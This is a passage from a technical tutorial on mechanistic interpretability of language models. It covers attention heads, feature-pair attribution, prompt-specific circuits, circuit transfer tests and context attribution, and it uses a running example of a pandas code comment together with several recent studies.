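The attention feature detects the French phrase perfectly but has no useful effect on the language of the answer. In the last layer, a gradient-based attribution score was misleading. It marked the most selective French features as causes of the output, but adding them produced French in at most 3% of cases, and removing them did not reduce the share of French answers, which went from 71% to 77%. Those features probably reflect an output language that is already determined.

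The German features are necessary for the switch but not sufficient to cause it. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German makes up less than 1% of the training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because another autoencoder, trained on text without the Latin phrases, had a German feature that produced German in 93% of cases.

The comparison may favour the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier layer. An intervention there can block all the routes through that position, while an intervention on one layer's attention leaves the other layers in place. The failure of one attention feature therefore doesn't mean that attention is irrelevant, and Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which early attention heads combine the three words of the French phrase. The result does mean that even when a component responds reliably to the context, an intervention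 is needed to show that it affects the output. In the pandas example, noising A lowers the logit difference from 1.5 to 0.7, which is good evidence that A does more than detect the comment.

### New input, familiar heads

Even if A causes the changed answer, it may not have a special role in handling comments about removed functions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Latin phrases use heads of their own in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For each real phrase, they made ten fake ones with the same number of tokens in each word. They copied each head's average output with the real phrase into runs with a fake one and measured the change in the log-probability of the first French or German token. They used this measure to pick the top ten "trigger heads".

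They found the top ten "language heads" in a similar way, by comparing a passage already in French or German with an English one. The two lists of ten shared three to six heads, which is 0.18 to 0.43 of all the heads on either list. The expected overlap for two random lists is below 0.01.

An unfamiliar input can work largely through heads that the model already uses for ordinary tasks. The pandas comment could work this way too. Head A might promote `pd` whenever the code is about to call a pandas function, and the comment may be just one of many inputs that activate it. Calling A a "removed-function head" would then be wrong, even though noising A reduces the comment's effect. An experimenter could check this by measuring A's contribution on ordinary lines that call `pd.read_csv` or `pd.merge`.

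However, sharing heads is weaker evidence than it may seem. Four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. For the head with the strongest overlap, the similarity between its average outputs in the two settings ranged from 0.13, which is close to unrelated, to 0.80 across models and languages. Ablating the shared heads made German text harder to predict than ablating random heads did, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because French is close to a default language for these models, but backup heads could also explain it.

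### Why a head attends to the comment

A's attention to `removed` has several possible explanations. A might respond to statements about missing functions, to any mention of pandas, or to any comment. The attention weight on this prompt would be the same in each case, but the explanations predict different behaviour on other prompts.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by dividing up the attention score, the number a head calculates for each token before the softmax. They describe the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiply out the result:

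$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, \big(v_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_a$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the position that attends, $g_b$ is the activation of feature $b$ at the position it reads from, and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the features' directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features to the score.

Suppose A's score for `removed` is 3.0. If 2.2 comes from pairing "a pandas call comes next" at the equals sign with "this function no longer exists" in the comment, replacing `removed` with `retained` should lower the score to about 0.8. If the 2.2 comes from "pandas is mentioned" instead, the swap should hardly change the score.

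The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In one case, Haiku had to complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their previous method showed that the answer came from the token "Sally", but not why the model had attended to it. The new method showed that the relevant heads respond to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention calculation, Haiku gave common aunt names instead of "Sally".

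The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence for another plausible explanation, that Haiku first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

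The scores still don't fully explain attention, because tokens compete for it. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find which competitors matter. Some of the residual stream also remains in the error terms. The researchers label each head by its role on the prompt they are studying and expect it to have other roles on other prompts.

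### One average circuit or several

A head may also receive different signals on different prompts, in which case there is no single answer to why it attends where it does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It needs only one forward pass and no second prompt:

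1. Start with a head that directly affects the answer and attends strongly from one token to another.
2. Split the residual stream at these tokens into the outputs of earlier components. Project each output onto the directions that the head's query-key matrix compares, which come from a singular value decomposition. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal.
3. Rank the signals with integrated gradients, and remove them from the top until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones that caused the head to attend there.
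4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

The third step recalculates the attention weights over all tokens, so it accounts for the competition that individual scores leave out.

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the kind of sentence about John and Mary that earlier studies used. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into smaller groups that depended on surface wording, such as whether the sentence started with "While" or "Then".

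In GPT-2, one name-copying head (layer 9, head 9) does the same job whether the correct name comes first or second, but it receives different signals. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, this mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A circuit averaged over both kinds of prompt would combine two ways of finding the name and might not accurately describe how the model handles any single prompt.

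The comments `# pandas 2 removed DataFrame.append` and `# use concat here, not append` may both lead the model to A, but through different circuits, so experimenters should compare the circuits for individual prompts before averaging them.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups. A language model wrote the descriptions, and they passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test required only that a language-model judge accept a description more often for text where the signal is strong than for random text. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. If a pandas comment works by changing what an MLP recalls, ACC++ would miss much of the explanation.

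### Different circuits, one computation

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by changing the inputs but not the task. Each prompt has five random words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model has to repeat the target. The researchers made one set of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and a fifth set that mixed the bands. They ran a circuit search three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

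The circuits seemed to specialise. In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, they kept 3.2% of the model's connections, compared with 2.5% for very common words. A researcher who compared only the lists of connections could reasonably conclude that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

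In a transfer test, however, Pythia-1.4B's circuits worked almost as well on other bands' prompts as on their own, with 86% accuracy compared with 88%. The researchers ran each circuit with every connection outside it carrying values from a prompt without the repetition. The search for circuits was also unstable. Only 21% to 27% of the connections in that model appeared in all three runs on the same band, although circuits from different runs performed equally well. A core limited to connections found in all five sets lost accuracy. Using the connections found in at least three sets recovered at least 99% of that loss in every model except the smallest.

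To check that the test can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue token meant that the model should copy the answer from the prompt, and another meant that it should ignore the prompt and use a table it had memorised. This is much like the choice between following a comment and following a habit. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table on MLPs. The transfer test clearly distinguished the two rules:

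| Circuits compared | Overlap of connections | Accuracy on their own prompts | Accuracy on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, different word frequencies | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |
| Two-rule models, different rules | 0.21 | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The last figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

The results depend on keeping only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which makes an incomplete circuit look much better. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points. Studies of code models that select whole heads could therefore overlook missing connections and real differences between circuits.

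Some of the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker than the paper suggests. For its main measure, the paper adds a band's remaining connections to the strict core, and other bands benefit 81% to 97% as much as the band itself. But the gain equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections seem to include many that several bands share, which would help the other bands too.

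In another test, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and the model almost always gave the answer from the other prompt. In three of the models, they did this at the last layer, where the swap would have this effect whatever mechanism had produced the answer.

Transfer was also uneven. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on common words, but its circuits for common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well overall, but the imbalance mostly reversed. For code, a circuit found with `df` would still be worth testing on unusual variable names.

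In the ACC++ results, the two groups of circuits in GPT-2 use different signals, which is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than different connections alone. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other group's prompts. Without that test, we can't tell how much the difference in signals affects the model's answer. For the pandas comment, the equivalent test is to find one circuit on prompts with comments and another on prompts with documentation, then run each circuit on the other's prompts.

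### Context that repeats what the model knows

So far, the comment has contradicted what the model would otherwise predict. If the model has already learned from newer code that `append` no longer exists, removing the comment may not change the answer. A low attribution score could then mean either that the comment is irrelevant or that the model's parameters already hold the same information.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) illustrates the problem with a similar example, documentation saying that `df.append()` works in pandas 1.x. To study the problem, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question's context combines six passages, three from a collection they used to fine-tune the models and three from a collection they kept out of the fine-tuning. They tested four methods,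 including ContextCite, that score parts of the prompt, on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

They argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank after the model has learned the passage's contents, but the ranks often changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. They also adapted the scores to predict whether each passage's information was in the model's parameters or only in the prompt. These predictions were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

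The changed rankings may be correct. ContextCite measures how much the answer depends on a passage, so a passage's score should fall if the model no longer needs it. Trinh and colleagues instead want to measure whether the passage contains knowledge that supports the answer. Both measurements are useful, but no experiment that only removes text can make the second. Fine-tuning may also have changed the rankings for reasons unrelated to the passages.

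The methods fail to identify the source partly because of the test's design, which uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages. Removing either kind of passage should therefore rarely change the answer, so the methods have little evidence of the source. Some of the held-out information may also have been in the models' original training data.

The benchmark scores passages, but the same ambiguity affects heads. Suppose a newer model has a logit difference of 3.0 with the unrelated comment and 3.2 with the relevant one. Head A's contribution rises from 0.1 to 1.6, while the contribution of the MLPs that recall `concat` falls from 2.9 to 1.6. The relevant comment changes how much each component contributes, but the model favors `pd` almost as strongly with the unrelated comment.

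An experimenter can separate the two sources by making them disagree. The comment could name a made-up replacement that the model can't have memorised, much as Basu and colleagues used a context that placed the Space Needle in New York. Alternatively, ablating the MLPs that recall `concat` would show whether the comment is enough by itself. But these experiments show only what the model can do when the sources disagree or one is missing. On the original prompt, both sources may contribute to an answer that either could produce alone.

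### From a finding to a prediction

A finding is easiest to defend when it is stated as a prediction of what an intervention will do in a named model on a described set of prompts. The replication by Dotsinski and colleagues shows why both details matter. The original 2024 study identified two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the false answer copied from the prompt. Multiplying these heads' attention to that answer by five makes GPT-2 give the true answer more often.

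The replication confirmed this, but the size of the effect depended on the prompt. The share of true answers rose from 5% to 46% with "Redefine", but reached only 31% with "Review". After the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones only for prompts about vehicles, computers and the internet. Many prompts about vehicles and computers contain the answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator". In Llama-3.1-8B, similar interventions on the most important heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

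The original experiment was reproducible, but the evidence only supports a claim about GPT-2 small with the prompt format and topics tested. It would therefore have been too broad to claim that certain heads determine whether language models in general rely on their context.

For the pandas example, such a claim might be that giving heads A, D and E in CodeLlama-7B their control values will lower the average logit difference between `pd` and `df` from 1.5 to about −0.6 on unfinished pandas assignments below a short English comment saying `append` was removed. Other researchers can test this on new repositories and may find that it is wrong.

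Each broader claim needs its own test. If the heads respond to the comment's meaning, the intervention should have a similar effect when the comment is paraphrased. If A attends to the comment because it describes a missing function, suppressing the missing-function feature in A's keys should reduce A's attention to the comment. If documentation works through the same mechanism, a circuit found with comments should also work on prompts with documentation. And if the circuit handles removed functions in general, it should also work for libraries other than pandas.
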